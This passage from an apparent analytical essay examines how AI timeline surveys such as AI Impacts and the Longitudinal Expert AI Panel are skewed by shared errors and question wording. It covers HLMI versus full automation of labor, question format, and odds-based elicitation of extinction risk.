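The change after the launch of ChatGPT fits this prediction. Between 2022 and 2023, the HLMI date moved 13 years closer, and the date for full automation of labor moved from 2164 to 2116. Forecasts also moved earlier for all four named occupations and for 21 of the 32 narrower tasks that appeared in both rounds. Between 2016 and 2019, by contrast, the forecast for human-level AI hardly changed, going from 2058 to 2060, while the date by which respondents expected AI to write a best-selling novel moved from 2059 to 2034. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the earlier date for the novel may reflect progress with transformers, the type of neural network behind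 modern language models.

Most of the people in these comparisons answered only one of the surveys. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, however, repeatedly surveys the same 339 experts from industry, academia and policy, along with superforecasters and members of the public. In 2025 and again nine months later, its organisers asked how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times. The experts' mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. But while 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level, 11% lowered theirs by more than one level.

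The two groups also give similar dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the survey defined roughly as affordable AI that outperforms nearly all professionals at non-physical work. Assuming that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, the median expert expects that to happen in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The groups could agree because both are right or because both relied on the same misleading evidence.

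Todd's comparison of forecasts with actual progress is more direct evidence of shared error. AI experts underestimated progress, and superforecasters and the general public underestimated it even more, although the three groups have very different training. Still, one unexpected burst of progress could have led all three to underestimate it, even if none has a lasting bias.

### Where researchers studied

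Comparing regions gives the clearest evidence that groups of researchers err together. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports that, in the 2016 survey, the combined forecast of respondents with an undergraduate degree from Asia gave HLMI a 50% chance within 30 years, compared with 74 years for those with one from North America. For the two largest countries in the sample, the figures were 28 years for China and 76 for the United States.

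The two regional forecasts for HLMI, 2046 and 2090, are 44 years apart, so whenever it arrives, at least one of them will be off by 22 years or more. Private errors would largely cancel within each region, so the region's respondents must share most of an error that large. Each date marks only a 50% chance of arrival, so arrival in 2060 would be compatible with both forecasts. Still, two groups that look at the same evidence and reach such different probabilities can't both be weighing it correctly.

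The difference remained after adjustment for gender, citations, seniority and question format. The regression implies that North American graduates expected a wait nearly three times as long as Asian graduates did, and European graduates a wait about 1.7 times as long. Citations and seniority had no significant effect. The pattern does not hold for every milestone. European graduates expected AI research to be automated soonest, in 80 years, compared with 109 for Asian graduates and 124 for North American graduates.

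Combining the two regions' forecasts partly cancels their errors only if one region's date is too early and the other's is too late. If HLMI arrives before 2046, both dates will be too late.

Later surveys also found a gap, but its size varied. The 11-year difference in 2023 is not directly comparable with the 44 years found in 2016, because it compares Asian graduates with everyone else, not only with North Americans. In the 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues found that Asian graduates expected waits 49% shorter than North American graduates did. But when they added features of the survey to their model, only the question format was a significant predictor.

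Nobody has established what causes the gap. By 2016, many of the Asian graduates were studying or working outside Asia, so they probably had access to much the same research as their colleagues. A difference in outlook is therefore a more likely cause than a difference in information.

### Interest and position

People who benefit from the impression that powerful AI is near may give early dates. Company leaders, for example, have to attract investors and staff, and their forecasts were slightly too optimistic in Todd's comparison. But they also see results that their companies have not published, so it is hard to tell whether their early dates reflect self-interest or better information.

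Position seems to matter less among everyone else. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* compares academic economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public. The median respondent in every group expects substantial advances in AI by 2030 and 2.5% annual growth in the US economy. Early results from the expert panel showed only small differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy experts. These forecasts mostly concern the next few years, so the groups could still disagree about HLMI.

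Researchers' subject may affect their forecasts more than their employer does. Among public predictions made since 2000, AI Impacts found a median date of 2033 for people researching AGI and 2051 for other AI researchers. Working on AGI may make people optimistic, or optimists may choose to work on it. The comparison also includes only 13 AGI researchers and 16 other AI researchers.

Researchers may also have a more personal interest in living long enough to see human-level AI. The so-called Maes–Garreau law holds that people predict it will arrive near the end of their lives, when it might still save them from death. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) tested this on the original MIRI collection of 257 predictions made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a timeline for human-level AI, and Armstrong reduced each to a single date, for example by taking the midpoint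 of a range.

Of the 55 predictions for which the person's life expectancy could be estimated, only 12, or 22%, placed AI within five years of the person's expected death. AI Impacts later removed duplicates and other doubtful entries, which cut the collection from 95 predictions to 65, then tested the idea another way. If people tended to predict that AI would arrive near the end of their lives, older people should expect much shorter waits, but the correlation between age and predicted wait was −0.017, practically zero. The collection is small and unsystematic, but both tests are evidence against this source of shared error.

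### Little prior thought

In 2023, only 7.6% of respondents said they had given "a great deal" of thought to when HLMI would be developed. Grace and colleagues cite this as evidence that the survey was not full of people with an ideological stake in the answer. It is also concerning because people without a considered view may fall back on impressions common in their field, or on a habit such as always placing AI a couple of decades away.

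The 7.6% figure somewhat exaggerates the problem because it counts only those who chose the strongest answer. On a similar question about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, 10.3% had thought "a great deal", but 1,113 people, about 40% of the sample, chose either that or "a lot". Respondents also do not seem to have been copying a known consensus. The organisers asked 671 of them how much they thought they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the timing of HLMI, and 44% answered "not much", while only 10% answered "a lot". The forecasts were so far apart that many respondents evidently did not know what their colleagues expected.

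More thought might not help much without feedback. Armstrong and Sotala cite psychological research that found experts judge best when a task repeats and they quickly learn whether they were right. Forecasting human-level AI meets neither condition, so a researcher can keep the same bias for a whole career.

If researchers' dates were casual impressions, they should resemble the dates lay people give. Armstrong and Sotala believed they did. They compared 62 predictions by "experts" with 33 by "non-experts", saw almost the same distribution of waiting times, and concluded that expertise added nothing.

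That conclusion was based on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data did not classify people as experts or non-experts. The column that Armstrong and Sotala had used for this appeared to record how each person had arrived at a prediction. One of its categories, "expert authority", roughly meant relying on an expert's intuition without giving further reasons, so an AI researcher who offered an argument or a model counted as a non-expert. Five people, including the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, were in both groups. Sotala (2016), in a post with the same title, confirmed the mistake and attributed it to a misunderstanding about what the data meant.

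Grace did not have time to repeat the comparison with a proper classification of experts. The nearest substitute is AI Impacts' grouping of predictions made since 2000. The median prediction was 2051 for AI researchers outside AGI, 2030 for futurists and 2101 for everyone else. These figures mean little because the last two groups had only six people each.

In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute made a much larger comparison on the narrower question of when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median expert answered 2030 and the median member of the public 2037, so on this question, at least, expert forecasts are not just lay impressions.

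## How far the answers move when the wording changes

Expert forecasts can be better than lay impressions and still depend heavily on how the question is worded. AI Impacts can measure this dependence because its software assigns different wordings to respondents at random. The groups differ only by chance, so a large difference between their answers must come from the questionnaire. If the wordings describe the same event, that difference is a framing effect.

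### Tasks or occupations

The largest gap in the AI Impacts surveys is between HLMI, which requires machines that can do every task, and full automation of labor (FAOL), which requires machines that can do every occupation. Grace and colleagues give these years for a 50% chance, all taken from combined curves:

| Round | HLMI | FAOL | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
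| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

The curves start much closer together. In the 2023 survey, the combined forecasts reached a 10% chance of HLMI in 2027 and of FAOL in 2037.

The later date for jobs is also inconsistent with the earlier date for tasks, since machines that can do every task should already be able to do every job. In the 2016 survey, respondents from Asia, Europe and North America all put the automation of AI researchers at least 80 years away. Yet according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, the HLMI group gave an even chance that machines would do every task, presumably including AI research, within 45 years.

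Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap. They point out that the questions differed in more than one word. Only the HLMI group was told to assume that science continues without major disruption, and only the FAOL group first worked through a series of individual occupations.

The instruction to assume that science continues undisrupted can explain little of the gap between the HLMI and FAOL answers. Among people who gave probabilities for fixed periods in 2023, the median chance within 20 years was 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL. If both groups had the same event in mind and differed only in that assumption, the chance of science continuing undisrupted for 20 years would have to be about 0.02/0.30, or 7%. A typical AI researcher would then have been 93% sure of a catastrophe or a ban by 2043, which is implausible.

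A more likely explanation is that respondents understood the two milestones differently. In the preprint of the 2023 results, Grace and her co-authors suggested that people may think of physical work when they read about occupations but not when they read about tasks, and that some may have forecast when workers would actually be replaced, although they were asked to consider only feasibility. Respondents may also take "task" to mean something narrow and well specified, whereas a job includes vague, unwritten responsibilities. If they read the questions in these ways, part of the gap reflects a difference between the two events rather than a pure framing effect.

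An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by giving the disruption instruction to half of the FAOL group and leaving out the individual occupations for another random half. Adamczewski found that other writers have reported the HLMI date far more often than the FAOL date, so readers of the headline results seldom learn that the two dates differ.

### Years or probabilities

The effect of question format is easier to interpret because both groups read the same definition. Grace and colleagues combined the 2023 answers separately for each format. The chance of HLMI reached 50% after 17 years in the fixed-probabilities format, where respondents name years, and after 34 years in the fixed-years format, where they give probabilities. This 17-year difference is larger than the 13-year drop in the combined date between 2022 and 2023.

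These figures come from fitted curves, but the effect is just as clear in the answers themselves. Adamczewski lists the median answer to each question before any fitting:

| Milestone | Fixed probabilities: years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | Fixed years: chance within each period |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 5, 20 and 50 | 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20, 50% within 40 |
| FAOL | 40, 70 and 100 | 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20, 10% within 50 |

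The fixed-years format doubled the forecast time to HLMI at both points that can be compared directly, from 5 to 10 years for a 10% chance and from 20 to 40 years for a 50% chance.

For FAOL, one group's median answer was 70 years until a 50% chance, while the other group's was a 10% chance within 50 years. These answers are closer than they look because they refer to different dates. A straight line between the first group's answers for 40 and 70 years gives about a 23% chance at 50 years, a little more than twice the second group's median.

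The fixed-years group also never indicated when FAOL would become more likely than not. Its last period ended after 50 years, when the median chance was still 10%, so the group's probabilities for later years come from the fitted curves. The combined FAOL date of 2116, 93 years after the survey, therefore depends partly on the shape of those curves and is not directly comparable with the raw median of 70 years.

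The question format also matters for a single, familiar job, so vagueness about "all tasks" cannot be the whole cause of the format effect. When AI Impacts asked some respondents for the year in which the automation of retail salespeople would have a 50% chance, about 85% named 2043 or earlier. When it asked others for the probability by 2043, the median was 50%, so roughly half of them put the 50% date at 2043 or later.

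*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports that the question format affected answers to every prediction question in 2016, as well as in pilot studies. Its regression, which adjusts for region, gender, citations and seniority, implies that the fixed-probabilities format shortened the expected wait for HLMI by about 29%. That evidence was fairly weak (p = 0.044), but the effect had the same direction in 2022 and 2023, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The 2016 organisers found no clear guidance on which format produces more accurate forecasts, so they averaged the two.

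Nobody has shown why the formats differ. One explanation that fits the direction of the difference is that asking for the year in which HLMI becomes 90% likely suggests that there is such a year. A respondent who doubts that HLMI will ever arrive can answer 5% or 0% in the fixed-years format, but has to invent a distant date when asked for a year. Some people apparently did this for FAOL, because the mean answer for a 50% chance was about 784,000 years.

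The other explanation is that respondents prefer small numbers. Writing 20 years instead of 30 makes the forecast earlier, while writing 30% instead of 50% makes it later. The preference would therefore push answers in the two formats apart in the direction the surveys found. This is only a conjecture, and AI Impacts' data cannot confirm it because each respondent used one format throughout.

Forecasts can be quite stable when the wording stays nearly the same. Machine-learning researchers in the 2016 AI Impacts survey gave a median date of 2057 for a 50% chance of HLMI. In 2017, Toby Walsh asked other groups an almost identical question, and the medians were 2061 for AI experts and 2065 for roboticists. These three dates are much closer together than the HLMI and FAOL dates from randomly chosen groups within the same profession, although agreement among groups does not show that the date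 is right.

### Extrapolating from past progress

AI Impacts also estimated a date without asking respondents for one, by assuming that progress in their own areas would continue at the speed they had seen so far. In 2023, the median projection reached human level after 19 years, which is close to the 24 years in the combined HLMI forecast and much shorter than the 93 years for FAOL.

The agreement with the HLMI forecast is weaker support than it appears. A typical area may reach human level in 19 years, but machines cannot do every task until the slowest area has caught up. If half the areas need longer than 19 years, HLMI should also need longer. But assuming constant speed probably makes the projected dates too late. These errors work in opposite directions, so the 19-year figure may be close to the HLMI forecast partly by luck.

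### Questions about extinction

Rewording does not always move the answers far. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked each participant one of three similar questions about how likely AI was to cause human extinction or an equally permanent and severe loss of human power. One asked about future AI advances in general, and another asked specifically about a human inability to control advanced AI. The median answer to each question was either 5% or 10%.

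All participants also divided 100% probability among five possible long-run effects of HLMI, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", and the median for the worst outcome was again 5%. Across the four questions, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave the terrible outcome at least a 10% chance.

The answers were not quite coherent. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so the question about loss of control should have drawn lower estimates than the general question. But 51% of the people asked about loss of control gave a probability of at least 10%, compared with 47% of those asked the general question. The difference is small enough to be due to chance.

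The medians may also look steadier than the underlying opinions because people like round numbers. Someone who thinks extinction is unlikely but possible may write 5% or 10% under any of these wordings, without distinguishing 5% from 0.5%. All the versions used percentages, so their agreement doesn't show whether the answers would have changed if small risks were expressed another way.

The Forecasting Research Institute tested this on the public. It asked 912 college graduates for percentages, then returned to people from the same sample with ten examples of known probabilities. These included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming a US president (1 in 10 million). This time, participants filled in the number X in a "1 in X" chance. Their median estimates fell enormously:

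| Event by 2100 | As a percentage | As odds, after examples | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000-fold |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000-fold |

The often-quoted factor of 750,000 applies to the estimate of extinction from all causes. The effect on the AI estimate was slightly smaller, but still close to six orders of magnitude.

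The experiment does not isolate a cause because the institute introduced the examples and the odds at the same time. It also compared a group's second answers with its first instead of assigning the two methods at random. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the institute's research director, described a follow-up without the rarest examples, in which several participants chose the lowest number on the new list. He did not know whether they were badly calibrated or were using it to indicate that the risk was very low.

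The change to odds may have contributed. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally perceive a 5% chance as less risky than a 1-in-20 chance. A participant expressing the same slight worry in both formats might therefore choose a smaller probability when answering in odds. Percentages are also awkward below 1%, where they need decimals. But the research concerns people reading probabilities, not producing them, and it gives no reason to expect an effect anywhere near 750,000-fold.

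Examples can also make an estimate more accurate. In the same interview, Karger asked the host, Luisa Rodriguez, for the chance that a person in the United States would die from a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez first guessed less than one in a million. After hearing that the chance for lightning was 1 in 300,000, Rodriguez changed the answer to about 1 in 70,000, close to the actual chance of around 1 in 50,000. This single success is weak evidence, especially for forecasts of human extinction, which has no past cases to compare with as sting deaths do. Still, the lower answers in the institute's experiment could be either an improvement or a new error.

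At the time of the interview, the institute had not tried the method on experts or superforecasters. Grace and colleagues think that knowledge of AI and quantitative training may make researchers less susceptible. They also found that respondents who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes, the opposite of what we would expect if experience with rare events simply lowered estimates. But people who are worried about AI may think about its risks more, so this comparison cannot replace an experiment.

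### Mechanisms behind wording effects

Psychologists and survey researchers have studied several ways that wording affects answers. Most of the classic experiments were about ordinary facts or political opinions, and they often apply to AI forecasts only by analogy.

One mechanism is the unpacking of an event into its parts. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler's support theory, published in 1994, holds that people judge descriptions of events, not the events themselves. Each description brings to mind a certain amount of evidence, called its support, s. The judged probability of an event A is

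P(A) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(not A)]

A more detailed description usually brings more evidence to mind. In one of Tversky and Koehler's experiments, students estimated, on average, a 58% chance that a randomly selected death was due to natural causes. Other students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their average estimates added up to 73%.

Support theory might partly explain why the FAOL dates are so late. Full automation has not happened by a given date if even one occupation is not yet automated. The questions about surgeons, AI researchers and an occupation likely to be among the last may have led respondents to think of more occupations that would be hard to automate. Suppose a respondent's support for FAOL by some date is 4 and their support against it is 6, so their judged probability is 40%. If thinking about particular jobs doubles the support against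 it to 12, the probability falls to 25%, although the respondent has learned nothing new. AI Impacts did not vary the list of occupations separately, so this explanation is untested.

The list could also have affected the answers through question order. In 1948, Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley asked Americans whether the United States should admit communist reporters and let them send home the news as they saw it. About 36% agreed when this question came first, compared with 73% when it followed a question about whether the Soviet Union should give American reporters the same freedom. The earlier question evidently made people think about fairness between the two countries. Respondents to the FAOL questionnaire may similarly have used the hard jobs in earlier questions as the standard for "all occupations".

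The options on a form can also influence answers, because respondents treat them as information about what is normal. In 1985, Norbert Schwarz and colleagues published an experiment in which German adults reported how much television they watched each day. When the scale ran from "up to half an hour" to "more than two and a half hours", 16% chose the top option. When it began with "up to two and a half hours" and had several higher categories, 38% reported watching more than that.

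The periods in a fixed-years question might have a similar effect. Respondents who see 10, 20 and 40 years may infer that the organisers consider these the relevant dates. The final period was 40 years in the HLMI question and 50 years in the FAOL question. To measure the effect, AI Impacts would have to randomly assign respondents different periods for the same milestone.

Anchoring is the tendency of people's estimates to shift toward a number they have just seen, even an uninformative one. Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed this in 1974 with a wheel of fortune they had rigged to stop at 10 or 65. Participants said whether African countries made up more or less than that percentage of United Nations members, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65.

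Of these mechanisms, anchoring has been tested most closely on a question about AI, in the institute's experiment with rare events. The participants who chose the lowest number on the list were plainly influenced by it. But unlike the numbers on the wheel, the examples were true and relevant probabilities, so some participants may have learned from them how small a risk can be.

Adding an example to a question does not always change the answers. In 2023, AI Impacts asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research and gave respondents four examples of such research. A random half also saw a fifth example, about bias in AI, which did not affect the results. This does not rule out larger effects on forecasts, since the question was about priorities rather than a date or a probability, and a fifth example may add little to four.

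Finally, respondents may have no opinion until someone asks for one. In a study published in 1980, George Bishop and colleagues asked people in the Cincinnati area about repealing the "Public Affairs Act of 1975", which did not exist. About a third gave an opinion anyway. John Zaller and Stanley Feldman proposed in 1992 that even on real issues, most people hold a mixture of considerations rather than a single, finished opinion, and answer from whichever considerations come to mind.

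This would explain why small changes in a questionnaire can greatly change the answers of AI researchers, few of whom had thought much about the date of HLMI. They could still know a lot about AI, since a person can have relevant knowledge without having turned it into a probability for 2043. But the AI Impacts surveys do not test the explanation directly, because each person answered only one version. The results show that groups contradicted each other, but not that any individual would have.

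### Predicted votes presented as probabilities

A dispute in late 2025 was about the options in a forecasting question and what the answers meant. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* includes a question with slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI capabilities at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person around eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher with occasional guidance. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and independently develops cures for cancer.

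The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for the general level of progress. The average expert's answer was 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one. The original report and the announcement in *Introducing LEAP* presented these percentages as the chances of the scenarios, which the panel had not been asked to estimate.

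Bouchard (2025) objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* that a predicted vote share does not reveal a probability. For example, a forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote is compatible with a much higher chance of winning the election.

The same problem arises with the scenarios. Suppose one panelist is certain that opinion in 2030 will be divided and that 23% will choose the rapid scenario, well behind the moderate one. This panelist answers 23%, but gives the rapid scenario no chance of winning the vote. Another thinks there is a 23% chance of a breakthrough so obvious that everyone will choose the rapid scenario, and that otherwise nobody will. This panelist also answers 23% when averaging over the two outcomes, but answers 0% when naming the most likely one. Readers cannot tell from the published average which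 belief a panelist held, and they cannot recover the probabilities from it without knowing how each panelist understood the question.

Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report, initially defended the use of probabilities. A later vote lets the institute score the forecasts and reward accuracy, even though no objective measurement can settle which scenario fits best. Murphy agreed that the report should explain this method more clearly and mention that the scenarios were only the best match. After further criticism from the writer titotal, the institute changed the report. By 2 December 2025, according to Bouchard, it described the 23% as the share of panelists whom the average expert expected to choose the rapid scenario. The institute corrected its announcement in the same way.

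The correction did not address Bouchard's first objection, which was to the scenarios. Bouchard thought even the slow scenario was very ambitious, and argued that offering it as the lowest option could pull answers towards faster progress. Murphy replied that "best matching" also covered slower progress, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already come true.

The slow scenario's place at the bottom of the list may have influenced the panel, whether or not the scenario was ambitious. Giving a random half of the respondents a different range of options, as in the television experiment, would test this. The institute had published answers to only one version of the question, though Murphy wrote that the institute was including tests of framing in the panel's surveys.

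## What wording effects show about the worth of the answers

If a change of wording can move a date by decades, the dates may be worth very little. Yudkowsky (2017), a writer on AI safety, drew roughly this conclusion in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, soon after the first AI Impacts results appeared. The essay compared the 121 years that one random group gave for all occupations with the 44 years that the other gave for all tasks. Yudkowsky's explanation was that the survey had asked people for "an estimate they can't estimate", and that they sensed which answer was socially desirable.

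Written out in steps, the sceptical argument is:

1. Two wordings ask about the same event.
2. A person with a settled belief about that event would answer both alike.
3. Random groups from the same profession give very different average answers to the two wordings.
4. So most respondents have no settled belief, and at least one of the averages is far off.
5. A larger sample would not help, because each average would only settle more firmly on its own date.

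Nobody disputes that the averages differ. In 2023, 875 people answered the HLMI question in the fixed-probabilities format and 837 in the fixed-years format, and a 17-year gap between groups that large is not due to chance. The survey's organisers also accept much of the conclusion. Grace and colleagues write that such shifts suggest even the combined answer to any particular question is not an accurate guide, and in the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace puts inconsistency between wordings first among the survey's serious limitations. People still disagree about whether the wordings describe the same event and, if they do, how much information the answers still provide.

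### The smallest possible error

If two forecasts of one event are A and B, and the event arrives at T, the two errors must together cover the distance between the forecasts:

|A − T| + |B − T| ≥ |A − B|

The larger error is therefore at least half the gap.

| Forecasts compared | Earlier date | Later date | Gap in years | Smallest possible error of the worse forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI in the two formats, 2023 | 2040 | 2057 | 17 | 8.5 |
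| HLMI and FAOL, 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 | 37.5 |
| HLMI and FAOL, 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 | 52 |
| HLMI and FAOL, 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 | 34.5 |

The worse of two forecasts has the smallest possible error only if the event arrives exactly halfway between their dates, which for HLMI and FAOL in 2023 would be the middle of 2081. If machines can first do every task and every job in 2035, the two dates will have been 12 and 81 years too late. Calculating the smallest possible error doesn't show which date is worse, and one of them could be exactly right. This calculation also can't detect an error that all the wordings share. The medians of 5% and 10% for human extinction are close together, so the smallest possible error is small, but they could all be far too high or too low.

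Strictly, a 50% date is not a prediction that the event will happen in that year, so a fairer test compares probabilities. If the evidence in 2023 justified a single probability, p, of arrival within 20 years, at least one of the fixed-years medians, 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL, missed it by 14 percentage points or more. The expected Brier score of a forecast q is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

where the first part is unavoidable and the second is the penalty for choosing the wrong probability. A miss of 14 points costs about 0.02, while the unavoidable part, if p is 16%, is about 0.13. By this measure the disagreement could be fairly cheap over 20 years, because both groups thought that arrival by 2043 was less likely than not. It would be much more expensive for someone planning for the 2070s, when one combined forecast treats the event as probable and the other does not.

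### Whether tasks and occupations are one event

The survey's wording suggests that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) are at least very close. AI Impacts' 2022 questionnaire defined FAOL as the point when "for any occupation, machines could be built to carry out the task", which treats an occupation as a kind of task. On that reading, FAOL cannot arrive after HLMI.

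This is enough for the calculation, even if the two milestones are not identical. If FAOL arrives no later than HLMI, then the errors in the 2116 forecast for FAOL and the 2047 forecast for HLMI must add up to at least 69 years, so at least one forecast is wrong by at least 34.5 years.

Respondents who expect a long delay before the last few jobs can be automated should forecast late dates for both FAOL and HLMI. If each of 20 occupations independently has a 95% chance of being automatable by 2070, the chance that all 20 are is 0.95²⁰, or only 36%. That might be a good reason to put FAOL late, but it also applies to HLMI, which requires machines to do the hard tasks that make up hard occupations.

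The jobs respondents named also count against the idea that the word "occupations" made them think of physical work. When Grace and colleagues asked in 2023 for an occupation likely to be among the last to become automatable, the most common answers were in computing and mathematics (91 answers), science (77), healthcare (56), management (49), and the arts, sports and media (39). Construction and other manual trades were not in the top five. Many respondents apparently expected work like their own to be automated last, perhaps because they know its difficulties best.

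The questions asked before the FAOL question may also explain why its date is later than the HLMI date. A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's essay suggested that respondents, wanting to be consistent, gave each job a later date than the one before. By the time they reached "all occupations", they had already given a date for an especially late job and had to go later still. If so, the FAOL date depends partly on the list of jobs that came before it. The HLMI date isn't necessarily better, though, because thinking about surgeons and AI researchers may have reminded the FAOL group of real obstacles that the HLMI group overlooked.

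Both dates can still be defended if respondents understood the two questions differently. But if the respondents who produced the 2047 forecast counted only narrow, well-specified tasks, their date is weak evidence of when machines could replace all workers, which is how most readers interpret it.

### Two formats, one curve

The difference between the question formats is harder to dismiss, because both groups read the same definition and instructions and gave points on the same curve.

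Data cleaning could conceivably explain some of the difference. People who doubt that HLMI will ever arrive may have left the boxes for years blank, and Grace and colleagues discarded incomplete answers. But they kept answers such as "never", which they entered as 100 million years. Across all milestones, incomplete answers and answers without a numerical year made up less than 4% of the total. Adding back that many very late answers would still leave a median of 20 years far below 40.

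The formats are therefore about the same thing, but it is still open to doubt whether respondents have settled beliefs. Suppose that Ines, an invented respondent, thinks HLMI will become more likely than not between 20 and 40 years from now, and has no more precise view. She answers "20 years" when asked when the chance will reach 50%, but "30%" when asked for the chance within 20 years. An analyst would find these answers inconsistent, but both fit what she believes. She still knows something, since she rules out 5 years and 200 years.

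This vagueness may not be unique to AI researchers. AI Impacts' *Chance date bias* reports that workers on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, also gave later forecasts about AI in the fixed-years format. The cause may be how people generally turn beliefs into numbers, although AI Impacts had not come across the effect elsewhere.

A wording effect also does not prove that the respondents lack the relevant knowledge. The football fans had that knowledge, but only one of the two questions brought it out, and the final scores showed which one to trust. For HLMI the outcome is not yet known, so a reader who suspects that one format is good cannot tell which.

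### Changes over time and the order of milestones

Schuman (2012), in *Comment on David Moore's "What Single Polls and Their Marginals Tell Us (Or Not!)"*, warns against two opposite mistakes in reading opinion polls. "Survey fundamentalism" means taking the published numbers as a literal picture of opinion, while "survey cynicism" means dismissing them as worthless in the belief that investigators can get any result they like through clever wording. One way to avoid both is to compare only answers to the same wording, so that a constant bias cancels out.

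This works only if the effect of the wording stays the same over time. The organisers of the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans, tested this by running the same two experiments in 1974 and 1982. They gave random groups different versions of one question about the courts and another about women in politics. According to *Replication of Two GSS Question Form Effect Experiments* (1988), the wording effects generally reappeared and did not depend on the year. However, the experiments covered only two questions, both about attitudes.

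The AI surveys of 2022 and 2023 fit the same pattern surprisingly well. The wait for a 50% chance of HLMI fell from 38 years to 24, and the wait for FAOL fell from 142 to 93. The second drop is more than three times as large in years, but the two are almost the same as proportions, 37% and 35%, as if asking about occupations multiplied every wait by nearly four. The change also appears within a single question format. Among people who gave years for fixed probabilities, Grace and colleagues found that the average wait, leaving out extreme answers, fell by about 12 years for HLMI (with a margin from 8 to 17) and by about 38 for FAOL (13 to 62). These margins are wide enough that the close match in proportions may be partly luck, but the waits clearly fell under both wordings.

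Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved one year earlier, while the date for full automation of labor (FAOL) moved 28 years later. Only 97 people answered the FAOL question in 2016 and 202 in 2022, so much of that delay could be sampling error. Even so, someone who saw only the FAOL results would have concluded that researchers were becoming more cautious, while the HLMI results suggested no real change. A shift in opinion is therefore more believable when it appears in the answers to both questions.

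The order of milestones can also stay the same despite a wording effect, if the wording makes all the forecast dates later by the same amount. In 2023, for example, respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could prove publishable theorems, and both forecasts came from the same kind of question.

The order in which combined forecasts place milestones becomes unreliable when the questions differ in kind. The combined forecasts put HLMI, which covers every task, before the automation of surgeons and AI researchers. They also put it before the solution of a famous open problem in mathematics, even though solving such a problem is itself a task. Grace and colleagues caution that differences in format between the questions about tasks, jobs and general performance may have influenced the answers.

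Comparisons between groups that answered the same wording can also mislead. Schuman and Presser (1977), in *Question Wording as an Independent Variable in Survey Analysis*, compared several kinds of wording change in national surveys. Some mainly raised or lowered overall agreement. Others also changed how strongly answers were related to education, which could have changed an analyst's conclusions about who held which opinion. By analogy, a gap between Asian and North American researchers under one wording might be wider or narrower under another.

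### Averaging over several wordings

In the FAQ, Grace says that AI Impacts deals with the inconsistency by using several wordings. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel out across wordings, as they do across people.

The formula for the error of an average can be extended to cover this. Let K be the number of wordings, with the N respondents divided evenly among them, and let v be the variance of the wording effects, which are assumed to average zero over all the wordings the organisers might have used. Then

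Expected squared error = b² + rs² + v/K + s²(1 − r)/N

Extra respondents reduce only the last term. Extra wordings reduce v/K.

The two HLMI formats give a very rough estimate of v. Their dates each lie 8.5 years from their average, which implies a variance of 8.5² + 8.5², or 144.5, and a typical wording effect of about 12 years. With two formats, the wording error of the average is typically 8.5 years. Reducing it to three years would take 16 formats. The 2023 survey's 1,712 respondents do not reduce this error, because it depends on the number of formats.

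Averaging does not cancel the errors when all the wordings err in the same direction. Suppose HLMI arrives in 2033. The fixed-probabilities date of 2040 is then 7 years too late, and the fixed-years date of 2057 is 24 years too late. Their average, in the middle of 2048, is 15.5 years too late, which is also the average error from picking one of the two formats at random. If every reasonable wording would have produced a date between 2040 and 2060, adding fifty more wordings would have made the average more precise but still at least 7 years too late. In the formula, this error is part of b² or rs², which K does not affect.

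Errors common to all wordings are quite likely, because the same kind of people answer every version in the same month after reading the same news. Todd found that AI experts underestimated recent progress, which may be an example. The effects of different wordings also may not average to zero, because there is no list of all reasonable wordings from which to draw a fair sample. The organisers wrote a few questions that seemed sensible to them, and a different team might have written questions that all led to later dates. Schuman and Presser likewise found that combining several survey items into one index does not adequately solve the wording problem.

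Using several wordings is better than using one, even when the average is no more accurate. A survey that used only the fixed-probabilities format would have reported 2040 for HLMI with a narrow margin of error, and nobody would have known that another format gave 2057.

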